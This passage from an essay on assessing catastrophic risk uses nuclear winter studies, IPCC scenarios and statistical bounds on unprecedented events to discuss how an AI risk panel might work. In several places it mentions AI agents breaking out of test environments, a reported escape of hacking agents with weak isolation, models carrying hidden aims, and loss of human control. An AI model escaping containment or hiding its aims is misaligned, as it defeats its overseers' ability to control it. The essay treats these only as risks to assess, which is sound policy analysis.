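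So within five years a military-funded American committee, an international scientific union and the United Nations had all treated the danger as serious, even though there was no record of the harm. The three assessments weren't fully independent, since they drew on the same small literature. Still, premise 3 is false if it means that scientists need a record of the harm to agree on anything useful.

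Robock and colleagues say that the nuclear winter findings helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan to end the arms race, and they cite the two leaders' 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They may be right, but Robock's own work would share the credit, and both leaders had plenty of other reasons to want fewer weapons. Unlike the ozone treaty, which obliged its members to consult its panels, no arms treaty of the period obliged its members to consult a panel on nuclear winter.

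### The dispute over soot

Opponents also used the missing data as an argument. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a long feud between Sagan and Edward Teller, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore. Teller argued that there were too many uncertainties for anyone to know how a nuclear war would change the climate, though he did not directly deny that smoke could cool the planet. He also called Sagan a "propagandizer".

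Interest faded when the Cold War ended and picked up again in 2007, when university researchers began to study smaller wars. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (2008), Toon, Robock and Turco estimated that if India and Pakistan each used bombs with a total yield of 0.75 megatons, the fires would produce about 6.6 million tonnes of soot. In an earlier climate simulation by Robock's team, 5 million tonnes of soot cooled the world by up to 1.25°C on average and reduced rainfall by about 10%, and the cooling lasted for around a decade.

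In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the fires themselves, assuming a similar war and the amount of fuel found in an American suburb. It found that only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot would rise above 12 km. With that much soot, the climate model showed no statistically significant change in temperature, sunlight or rainfall.

The university estimate is more than twenty times larger than the Los Alamos one. Independent twofold errors in six factors would normally produce only about a 5.5-fold gap. Either some of the factors are much more uncertain than that, or one disagreement affects several of them.

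Dividing the calculation into steps helps locate the disagreement. The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, as the university researchers had assumed, and temperatures fell by as much as 2°C. Robock and colleagues cite several other groups with similar results, including one from Lawrence Livermore. Both sides therefore accept that the world will cool substantially if several million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere, but they disagree about the fires.

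In 2019 Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the simulated fire had never become a firestorm. The Los Alamos team agreed, but replied that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. Better surveys of what those cities contain and larger experimental fires could resolve much of this disagreement, whereas a purely theoretical argument about whether nuclear winter is real could go on indefinitely.

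Ross thinks the scientists' employers explain much of the pattern. University researchers have tended to find severe effects, while weapons laboratories have tended to question them, and the laboratories benefit when the government spends more on nuclear weapons. Ross adds that the laboratory scientists don't collaborate with the university researchers, who learn of the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. Ross sympathises with the university side, and many of its members campaign for disarmament, so motives don't settle which estimate is right. Seismologists' readings of the same explosions similarly matched their nationalities in 1959, but both camps in the nuclear winter dispute are mostly American.

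### Four scenarios and no model

The US Congress asked the National Academies to review the whole subject, and they published their report in June 2025. The committee divided the chain of events into six parts: how the weapons are used, the fires, the rise and spread of the smoke, the physical climate, ecosystems, and society. It described the evidence and main unknowns for each. It also set out four scenarios for future modelling: a large war with 2,000 warheads, a moderate one with 400, a regional one with 150, and a single explosion.

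The committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect any of the four scenarios to an outcome, so the report contains no estimate of, for example, what a war with 150 warheads would do to the wheat harvest. The committee explained that uncertainty accumulates along the chain, so the final result is less certain than any of the steps before it, even if scientists understand one part well.

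This choice was cautious, but because the report reaches no overall estimate, readers can use it to support opposite positions. Robock and colleagues write that it echoes the 1980s understanding that smoke in the stratosphere would cause a nuclear winter, and they quote its warning that this could "alter life on Earth to a degree never seen before in human history". According to Ross, the committee found too many uncertainties to say how particular wars would affect the climate or society. A politician could quote either reading alone, although the two are compatible. Robock and colleagues start with smoke that has already reached the stratosphere, while Ross starts with the war.

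The committee could have reported a range for each scenario, as the Research Council had done in 1985. A thirtyfold range is embarrassing to publish, but a government can learn more from it than from no number. But the committee also wanted to direct research, and its step-by-step list of missing data is probably more useful for that than another contested estimate would have been.

Robock and colleagues direct their strongest criticism at the US government. They report that the Pentagon agency that models nuclear war covers only the immediate effects, mainly blast and some fallout, and that the main federal agencies offer no money for research on the wider effects. They want Congress to require the Pentagon agency to model the missing effects and military planners to take account of them. This demand is reasonable even to someone who accepts the Los Alamos figures, because planners who ignore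 climate effects are in practice assuming there are none.

Robock and colleagues are less convincing when they write that the question is no longer whether a nuclear war could have severe environmental effects, but how to model them better. That may be right for a war with thousands of warheads, but the Los Alamos result contradicts it for a regional war, and Robock and colleagues themselves name the behaviour of the fires as a key unknown.

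### The vote for a new panel

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. Resolution 79/238, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), provides for 21 members who serve in a personal capacity. They are to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades. The Assembly will consider their final report in 2027. Unlike the UN's panel on AI, the nuclear panel can commission new studies, including modelling.

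Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, chairs the panel. In October 2025 she told governments that it had split into three working groups, covering physical effects, direct harm to people and ecosystems, and knock-on effects for economies and governments (*Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*). This again divides the harm into steps, and the panel has appointed a scientific secretary to look for gaps between the groups. Its work was still under way in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons.

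The UN General Assembly's voting record lists 136 countries in favour, 3 against, 29 abstaining and 25 not voting. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. China was the only country with nuclear weapons to vote in favour. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained, and the United States did not vote.

Nearly all the governments that could start a nuclear war declined to support a study of its effects. Their reasons seem to have had little to do with missing measurements, so their refusal is probably weaker evidence for premise 3 than it first appears. A British spokesperson quoted by Diaz-Maurin said that a nuclear war would obviously be devastating and that Britain did not need a panel to tell it so. France and Russia gave no official explanation.

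Testimony to the National Academies in 2023 suggests another motive. Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute that the US military's nuclear command sponsors, said the United States should not give Russia and China the impression that it is "self-deterred", meaning too worried about the environment to use its weapons. A government that relies on threats may lose something by accepting a finding, even one it believes is true. Some of its allies may feel the same. Participants at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) discussed Nordic abstentions on such resolutions, reportedly prompted by concern that others could use the studies to challenge NATO's nuclear policy.

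Better data would not remove that motive, but it would make refusal harder to defend, because opponents could no longer say, as Teller did, that nobody knows. An AI panel should expect the same kind of resistance from any government that thinks advanced AI will give it a military advantage. Governments approved the UN's AI panel without a vote eight months later, and it probably helped that military AI was outside its remit.

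### What carries over to AI

An AI panel could divide a feared harm into steps in the same way. For a pandemic created with AI's help, the steps might be that a person wants to cause one, gets correct instructions from an AI system, obtains the materials, succeeds in the laboratory, and releases a pathogen that spreads faster than health services can contain it. The panel could then match evidence to each step. The trial with novices, for example, bears only on the laboratory step.

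This would also help rival experts find out what they disagree about. Two panel members might disagree sharply about whether people could lose control of AI. After going through the steps, they might find that they both expect AI agents to break out of their test environments, and differ only on whether people could then shut them down. A realistic exercise in shutting agents down might then bring them much closer to agreement than another documented break-out would. The panel could also publish a conditional finding that both members accept, just as the two sides of the soot dispute could agree on one about cooling.

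The steps of an AI harm are much harder to combine than those of nuclear winter, where a single quantity, the mass of soot, links each step to the next. Fires produce soot, some of it reaches the stratosphere, and each gram there absorbs about as much sunlight as a gram over Kuwait. Physics also sets limits, since a city can't release more carbon than it contains. No comparable quantity connects a model's score on a cybersecurity test to its chance of escaping human control, and no conservation law limits the damage. A panel would have to link the steps with experts' estimates of probability, which are open to dispute in a way that the mass of soot over a square metre is not.

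Soot also doesn't adapt to what people do about it. The National Academies found that human behaviour is the main source of uncertainty at the two ends of their chain, which are the decisions made in a nuclear war and society's response to the damage. Almost every step in an AI risk involves people or AI systems that can change their plans, so the whole chain is like the parts of nuclear winter that scientists understand least.

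A list of steps also covers only the routes to disaster that someone has thought of. Researchers worked on the effects of nuclear war for more than thirty years before they calculated what the smoke would do. A careful panel in 1975 could have assessed fallout, dust and ozone loss step by step and still missed the smoke, which may be the deadliest effect. People have been studying catastrophic risks from AI for less time and with much less physics to rely on, so an AI panel should assume that its list is incomplete.

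## IPCC scenarios: findings that depend on stated assumptions

In 2025, the National Academies described four hypothetical nuclear wars without estimating how any of them would affect the climate. The IPCC, by contrast, reports how the climate would respond to several things people might do over the rest of the century, though it doesn't try to predict what they will do.

An IPCC scenario sets out assumptions about population, energy sources and whether governments limit emissions. Climate models then estimate how the air, oceans and ice would respond. The IPCC can therefore give governments projected temperatures for 2100 under each scenario without forecasting 75 years of elections and fuel prices. If rival governments accept these findings, premise 3 is doubtful, because nobody has measured the climate of 2100.

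### From storylines to temperatures

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the newest scenarios, which researchers designed with the IPCC's seventh assessment in mind. A steering committee first writes a short description of each future. Modellers then turn each description into yearly emissions using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and land use. Other teams feed those emissions into Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans and land. The IPCC then assesses the published results.

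Researchers have changed the starting point for climate scenarios several times. For its emissions scenarios of 2000, the IPCC started from four storylines, which six modelling teams developed into 40 scenarios. The storylines differed in how integrated the world became and in whether people put economic growth or the environment first. None of the scenarios included policies aimed specifically at climate change, and the IPCC treated all 40 as equally sound.

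The representative concentration pathways (RCPs) followed about a decade later. Each of the four started from the greenhouse gases in the air instead of a story about society. They were named after the extra heating in 2100, so RCP8.5, the hottest, has 8.5 watts per square metre. Climate modellers could start work on the RCPs before anyone had finished the stories, which came later as five shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs). These range from a sustainable world to one that grows rich on fossil fuels. SSP5-8.5 combines the fifth story with the highest level of heating.

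The new set has seven scenarios with plainer names. In the high scenario, governments roll back their climate policies. In the medium one, they keep their 2025 policies, and in the very low one, they cut emissions about as fast as the committee thinks feasible. The others fall in between or change course partway. According to Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the seven scenarios lead to 1.6 to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the previous set.

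Modellers have also changed what they assume and what they calculate. In the previous round, they took the amount of carbon dioxide in the air as given. Now most of them will start from emissions and calculate how much the land and oceans absorb, so differences between the models' absorption estimates will affect the results.

This process is slow. In the previous round, it took five years to get from the first emissions data to the final climate simulations, and by then some of the years the scenarios projected had already passed.

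### One finding in full

Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, give results for a provisional version of the medium scenario. As a conditional finding, they come to this:

*If governments keep roughly the policies they have now, the world will be about 2.8°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation. There is a 90% chance that the warming will be between 2.1 and 3.7°C, and about a 2% chance that it will reach 4°C.*

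The probabilities come from 841 runs of a simple climate model. The runs differ in how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases and in how much of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air. Hausfather's central estimate with the final emissions is 2.9°C.

The findings depend on more than current policies. The scenarios include a steady, average amount of volcanic activity. They also leave out any effect of climate change on people and the economy, which can't be right in a much hotter world. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that this omission matters most in the high-emissions scenarios. They left these effects out so that other researchers could add the damage afterwards without counting it twice.

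Warming depends on how sensitive the climate is as well as on emissions. In the high scenario, the central estimate is 3.3°C and the range is 2.5 to 4.4°C, which overlaps heavily with the medium scenario's range. If the climate proves more sensitive than scientists expect, a world that keeps its climate policies could warm more than the central estimate for a world that abandons them.

### Likelihood and confidence

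The IPCC has a fixed vocabulary for its uncertainty. Likelihood is the probability it gives to an outcome. Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change 2021*, the summary of the physical science in the IPCC's sixth assessment, set out these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
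| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence describes the strength of the evidence and agreement behind a finding, and is rated very low, low, medium, high or very high. It is separate from likelihood. Two people might both say a coin has a 50% likelihood of landing heads, but the one who has tossed it ten thousand times can have very high confidence in that figure, while the one who has never seen it has very low confidence.

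The IPCC doesn't always give a likelihood. Allan and colleagues judged it extremely likely that human-caused ozone depletion was the main reason the lower stratosphere cooled between 1979 and the mid-1990s, but they reported only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that people have contributed to Antarctic ice loss.

The IPCC's calibrated terms took decades to develop. Warin and Bisson (2026), in *AI-assisted longitudinal comparison of scenario knowledge representation in IPCC synthesis reports*, found that the early reports often relied on qualitative "if" statements, while later ones made more use of numbers and calibrated terms. An AI panel could quickly copy the finished scale, but it would need a finer one for catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both one chance in a hundred and one in a million, and a government would respond very differently to those two probabilities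 of a pandemic.

### The argument over scenario probabilities

The finding about the medium scenario includes a probability for the climate's response but none for the scenario itself. A government that wants the overall chance of some harm needs both:

P(harm) = sum over all scenarios of P(scenario) × P(harm if that scenario happens)

Suppose that only the medium and high scenarios are possible, and that the chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 is 2% under the medium scenario and 12% under the high one. (The 12% is invented for illustration.) If a government thinks the scenarios are equally likely, the overall chance is 7%. If it gives the medium scenario a probability of 90%, the overall chance is 3%.

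In 2001 the IPCC projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, based on several climate models and the emissions scenarios it had published in 2000. It did not say which part of that range was more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that people deciding how much to spend on avoiding a danger need to know how probable it is. He argued that if the experts don't tell them, they will make up their own probabilities with less knowledge than the experts have.

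Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. Probabilities for social futures would therefore be expert opinion that looked like science. A forecast can also change the behavior of the people it describes. If the IPCC announced that governments would probably fail to cut emissions, some governments might stop trying.

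A probability doesn't have to be a measured frequency, since people bet sensibly on elections that happen only once. But Schneider's proposal needed experts who were good at predicting energy use a century ahead, and it is not clear that such people exist.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities, because the existing methods require subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. But they do make probability judgements without numbers. They say that every scenario must be plausible, meaning that it has a non-negligible chance of happening, and that they expect the highest and lowest to be less likely than those in the middle. They also write that "plausibility is a subjective judgment", and critics have focused on this. *The apocalypse machine rolls on*, published by the American think tank AEI, objects that nobody formally assessed plausibility before choosing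 the "highest plausible scenario", so outsiders can't tell what the choice was based on. The objection is fair, and an AI panel that called a scenario plausible would face it too.

### How the worst case became the forecast

Schneider's fear that users would supply their own probabilities largely came true with RCP8.5. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Researchers chose it as a high case, at about the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy. But many people presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect if nothing changed. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

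Hausfather and colleagues estimate that scenarios without climate policy averaged about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Compared with that average, policy and cheaper clean energy have lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C. Comparing the current outlook with RCP8.5 instead gives a reduction of 1.7°C, which greatly overstates the world's progress.

Numerical probabilities might not have prevented this. When researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011, emissions had risen 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive. Experts asked for a probability at the time might well have rated the scenario too likely. Critics later questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal, in 2017, and pointed to falling clean-energy costs and flat coal use, in 2020.

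Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 implausible. When they retired the scenario, President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" and, according to Prater (2026) in *Factcheck*, wished the scenario "good riddance". The IPCC had not offered RCP8.5 as a forecast, and the scenario's retirement did not show that the models were wrong about the climate's response. But the public evidently has trouble telling a scenario from a forecast, especially after experts blurred the difference themselves for years.

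Researchers still disagree about which scenarios are plausible. In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, Pielke (2026) keeps only scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term projections. Their median warming is 2.1°C, and none has a central estimate above 3°C. On that view, the new high scenario is also too high. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), notes that warming in that scenario could still exceed 4°C because the climate's response is uncertain.

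### The ice sheets

Models of the climate's response can also be incomplete. Ice in Antarctica flows towards the sea, where floating ice shelves hold much of it back. When a shelf breaks up, the glaciers behind it can flow faster. Scientists saw this happen after the Larsen B ice shelf collapsed in 2002, but they could not use their models to predict how far the process might go on a warming planet.

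The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. The report said that this range left out future rapid changes in ice flow, because there was too little published research to estimate them, and that larger rises were possible. But it is easy to quote the range without these caveats, and anyone who did so would have understated the danger.

The 2021 report handled the problem differently. ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, from a group that campaigns on the world's ice and snow, gives the main ranges for 2100:

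- 0.28 to 0.55 metres with very low emissions
- 0.44 to 0.76 metres with intermediate emissions
- 0.63 to 1.01 metres with very high emissions

The IPCC added a low-likelihood, high-impact case outside its projected ranges for sea-level rise. It said that with very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes", as quoted by RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists.

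This is a clear improvement because a town choosing the height of a footpath can use the main range, while engineers choosing a site for a nuclear power station can plan for 2 metres. The IPCC included the extreme case without inventing a numerical probability for it. It described a physical process and said how high the water might get and by when.

### Checking old projections

A temperature projection can be wrong because people emit more or less than the scenario assumed, or because the climate responds differently than the model predicted. The method separates these two sources of error, so researchers can check each one.

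In 2020 Hausfather and three co-authors compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what had happened since. Ten matched the observations. After the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual causes of warming, such as greenhouse gas levels, 14 matched. The best-known miss was the middle scenario in a 1988 paper by the American climatologist James Hansen and colleagues, which projected about 50% more warming than occurred. Most of the error came from assuming too much methane and too many CFCs, partly because governments later restricted CFCs through the Montreal Protocol.

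This is good evidence that climate models predict the average response fairly accurately, but not that they do so for ice sheets, because ice sheets respond over centuries and nobody has watched one collapse.

The check was possible because scientists had measured both causes and effects. Allan and colleagues report that carbon dioxide reached 410 parts per million in 2019, 47% above its 1750 level, and that the world was 1.09°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in the late nineteenth century. For six decades, land and oceans have absorbed a nearly constant share, about 56%, of each year's human carbon dioxide emissions. Modellers can also test their models against natural warm periods, the most recent about 6,500 years ago.

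The IPCC had much less observational evidence when governments began to listen. In its first report, in 1990, it expected that detecting the stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations would take a decade or more. Bremer and Wagner (2025) nevertheless credit that report with a decisive role in creating the UN climate convention of 1992. In *A Model at its Limits*, a study based on interviews with nine IPCC authors, they also argue that the agreement each assessment reaches with governments about the state of knowledge is a more significant achievement than the report itself.

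So premise 3 is false for the IPCC. Countries that export oil and countries that are losing land to the sea have approved the same conditional findings, probably in part because they can accept an "if" statement without promising to act. That is also the method's main weakness. Bremer and Wagner describe a growing gap between knowledge and action, and note that some critics want the IPCC to abandon its task as futile.

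### Four AI scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios for AI, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Bengio and colleagues included them in the International AI Safety Report. (This is not the Hobbs who measured the smoke over Kuwait.) In each scenario, the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time grows at a different pace. The scenarios start from GPT-5, which managed tasks that take a person 26 minutes, and from a doubling time of seven months.

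| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Assumed growth | Task length after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks of a few hours, unreliably and with much human support | One more doubling, then none | 52 minutes |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on clearly defined tasks | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 12 hours |
| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on computers | Every doubling takes seven months | About 165 hours, or one working month |
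| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | About 157,000 hours, or nearly 80 working years |

The last column follows from the formula for the time that n doublings take, in months:

T = 7 × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)

Here r is 1.3 if progress slows and 0.9 if it accelerates. If progress continues at the same pace, T is 7n. Setting T to 60 months gives about 4.9 doublings if progress slows, 8.6 if it continues, and 18.5 if it accelerates. With r at 0.9, T never reaches 70 months however large n gets, so the formula implies infinitely long tasks before the end of the sixth year and can't be literally true for long.

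The fast scenario is also extremely sensitive to r, the percentage by which each doubling takes less time than the last. Hobbs and colleagues use 10%, which they call "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the same abilities would arrive in 2027 if r were 30% and in 2034 if it were 3%. They also describe a variant in which AI goes on to become superintelligent.

Like the IPCC's scenarios, these four have no assigned probabilities. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Seven of the nine also had roles in the Safety Report, Bengio as chair and six as senior advisers, so the two documents are not independent.

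Bengio and colleagues report probabilities for a related question, whether AI will soon make six years' worth of progress in two. In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while generalist forecasters with strong records gave 8%. A government might find these numbers more useful than four scenarios with no probabilities attached, although the gap between them shows how much they depend on who is asked.

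The OECD scenarios, published in February 2026 using information up to October 2025, quickly became outdated. At the rates that the UN panel reported in July, leading systems would have reached the plateau of the stalled scenario between December 2025 and March 2026. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a newer set from 2026, lists as a key finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase. An assessment cycle like the IPCC's would be far too slow for this subject.

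A more basic difference from the IPCC's scenarios is that these describe what the technology itself can do. A climate scenario describes what people do, and a model is then used to calculate what happens to the climate. Hobbs and colleagues discuss causes such as investment, energy and new algorithms, but they have no model for calculating what abilities a given amount of investment would produce, and they choose the abilities using expert judgement and trend lines. They also don't estimate how much harm each scenario would cause. The British set does include harm, but its "Take-Off" scenario assumes that badly aligned systems pose severe risks, as if a climate scenario began by assuming 4°C of warming.

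### A finding with a blank in it

Here is an AI finding in the IPCC's form:

*If the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every seven months until 2030, and companies supervise those systems as they did in 2026, then a lasting loss of human control by 2035 is \_\_\_\_ (\_\_\_\_ confidence).*

A panel can write the first half without much trouble, and it could fill the second blank with "very low". The first blank is hard to fill because informed people would defend almost every term on the scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "very likely". In the climate finding, the equivalent number came from 841 model runs. No model of AI systems and their overseers is trusted in that way. Structured expert elicitation could produce a number, but it would be a summary of opinions about the response instead of a calculation of it.

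The IPCC gives the probability of harm within each scenario but not the probability of the scenario itself. Estimating overall harm requires both, and an AI panel would have neither.

This may not be so different from climate science. The IPCC also has to report on responses it can't calculate, such as those of the ice sheets, and parts of the AI response have been measured. After the attack on Hugging Face, a panel could write that if a company runs a thousand capable hacking agents with isolation as weak as OpenAI's was in July 2026, some are likely to break out (low confidence, since this relies heavily on one well-investigated case). A regulator could act on that finding even though it is narrow.

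The difference is probably still large. The climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide changes little while scientists study it, so measurements from the 1980s remain useful, but developers replace AI systems every few months, and the new ones may respond differently to the same supervision.

The other reason is that in AI it is harder to separate what people do from how the system responds. Van Vuuren and colleagues can leave climate damage out of their emissions scenarios because it probably changes emissions only modestly, except in the hottest scenarios. The corresponding feedback in AI is that AI systems speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues say there is minimal empirical understanding of this feedback, yet whether progress continues or accelerates may depend on it. A panel that left it out to keep its method simple would omit much of what worries governments.

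For the worst outcomes, the IPCC's treatment of ice sheets is a better model than its temperature ranges. A finding that a lasting loss of control "cannot be ruled out" would be nearly worthless on its own, since almost nothing can be ruled out. The IPCC's statement was useful because it gave a process, an amount of sea level rise and a date. An AI panel would have to describe how control might be lost, how much damage might follow, and what people would probably see first.

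### An IPCC for risk models

In September 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of AI-assisted attacks and loss of control. To build this kind of risk model, researchers trace the steps from an AI capability to a harm and try to quantify each step.

The participants saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC, which draws on many independently developed models and gives governments one overall view. A result deserves more confidence when models with different assumptions agree on it, and when they disagree, comparing them shows which assumption is responsible. Two models might also rank the possible remedies in the same order despite disagreeing about the size of a risk, and that ranking may be all a government needs.

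Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they all miss the same thing, as ozone models did before 1985. AI risk models are especially likely to have this problem, because few experts know both AI and a field such as virology, and everyone has to use the same few experiments. The models also can't be checked against outcomes, a test that climate projections passed. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model can't be shown to be valid without that comparison, but its purpose is to help avoid those outcomes. They suggest validating parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its estimate for one step with the result of a randomised trial.

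The participants also worried that an AI version of the IPCC would understate the danger. They thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that it had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of the models. They expected AI developers to have similar commercial and geopolitical reasons to want their systems to look safe.

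The climate record only partly supports the claim that political pressure leads panels to understate danger. The old temperature projections were not consistently too low, and the misuse of RCP8.5 exaggerated the danger. The 2007 sea-level range is a much better example because it was too low, but missing science explains the error at least as well as political pressure does. The IPCC left rapid ice flow out of the range because it could not calculate it.

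An AI panel could make the same mistake without pressure from any government or company. Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may produce lower bounds on risk, because risk models can cover only some of the ways things might go wrong. A lower bound is adequate for deciding which safeguard to fund first, but it is dangerous to treat it as proof that a system is safe, and a developer would have a strong incentive to do so.

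## Putting a probability on an event that has never happened

To make a finding about loss of control, a panel would need a probability for something that has never happened. It could start with the record so far, since people have run AI systems for years without such a catastrophe. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much reassurance a clean record can give.

### What a clean record shows

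Suppose that an event has the same probability p in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without the event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true probability may be far lower, or zero.

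If AI systems have run for a total of 3,000 system-years (one system running for one year is a system-year) and none has permanently escaped human control, the bound is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand per system-year. A company running 1,000 systems at that rate should expect about one escape a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million system-years without an escape.

The rule also assumes that all the trials are alike, but AI systems change every few months. If 2,900 of the 3,000 system-years come from older models, only 100 are evidence about the newest one, so its bound is 3%. For a model that nobody has run, n is zero and the rule gives no bound. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network did not indicate that GPT-6 Astra would succeed.

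Copies of the same model are not independent trials, because if training has given the model a hidden aim, every copy has it. A thousand copies running for a year are then closer to one trial than to a thousand.

### Why survivors see a clean record

The same reasoning works much better for hazards that don't change over time. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). With a yearly risk of one in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk from natural causes is almost certainly lower.

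This method doesn't require a list of dangers, because our ancestors also survived the ones nobody has thought of. That would help an AI panel, whose list is probably incomplete, but the bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it offers no guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced.

Extinction also poses its own problem, because nobody can observe their own species' extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that even if cosmic catastrophes were very frequent, we would still find ourselves on a planet that had escaped them.

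*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) shows how far survivors can underestimate the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption and 5 survive one. People exist in 55 worlds, and only 5 of those have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the risk from how often they found an eruption would get 9%, when the true figure is 50%. The ratio of the true risk to their estimate grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. The paper concludes that history can't give us any confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

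The 200,000-year record remains mostly sound evidence despite this objection. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the time it might take a species to develop science. If extinction were very frequent, the survivors would usually be those that developed science unusually fast, so they would have a short history, whereas ours is long. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias changed the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if science always takes a very long and nearly fixed time to develop.

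Inferring safety from survival depends on a long record, and advanced AI has existed for only a few years. The fact that it hasn't killed everyone is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. A panel can learn more from smaller failures, because people survive to report them.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose that a developer instead gives the panel a detailed argument that its new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

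P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Say there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The risk is now about one in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would hardly change if the developer refined the calculation and got one in a billion.

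A second, independent argument would help much more. If it also has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If one sound argument is enough to establish the one-in-a-million figure, and the risk is still 1% when both are flawed, the total risk falls to about two in a million.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill someone. Checks of real-world spreadsheets found errors in about 88% of them.

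Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws separately in the theory, the model and the calculations. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through an error in the calculations, when one piece of software gave results in imperial units and another read them as metric. The models that ozone researchers used in the early 1980s left out the reactions on cloud particles, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

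A flaw in the argument could also mean the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a million can't fall much further. The adjustment hardly changes moderate estimates. An expert who says 10% and applies the same two 1% figures ends up at 9.9%. It lowers very high estimates, so an argument that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone deserves the same treatment as an argument that it is almost certainly safe.

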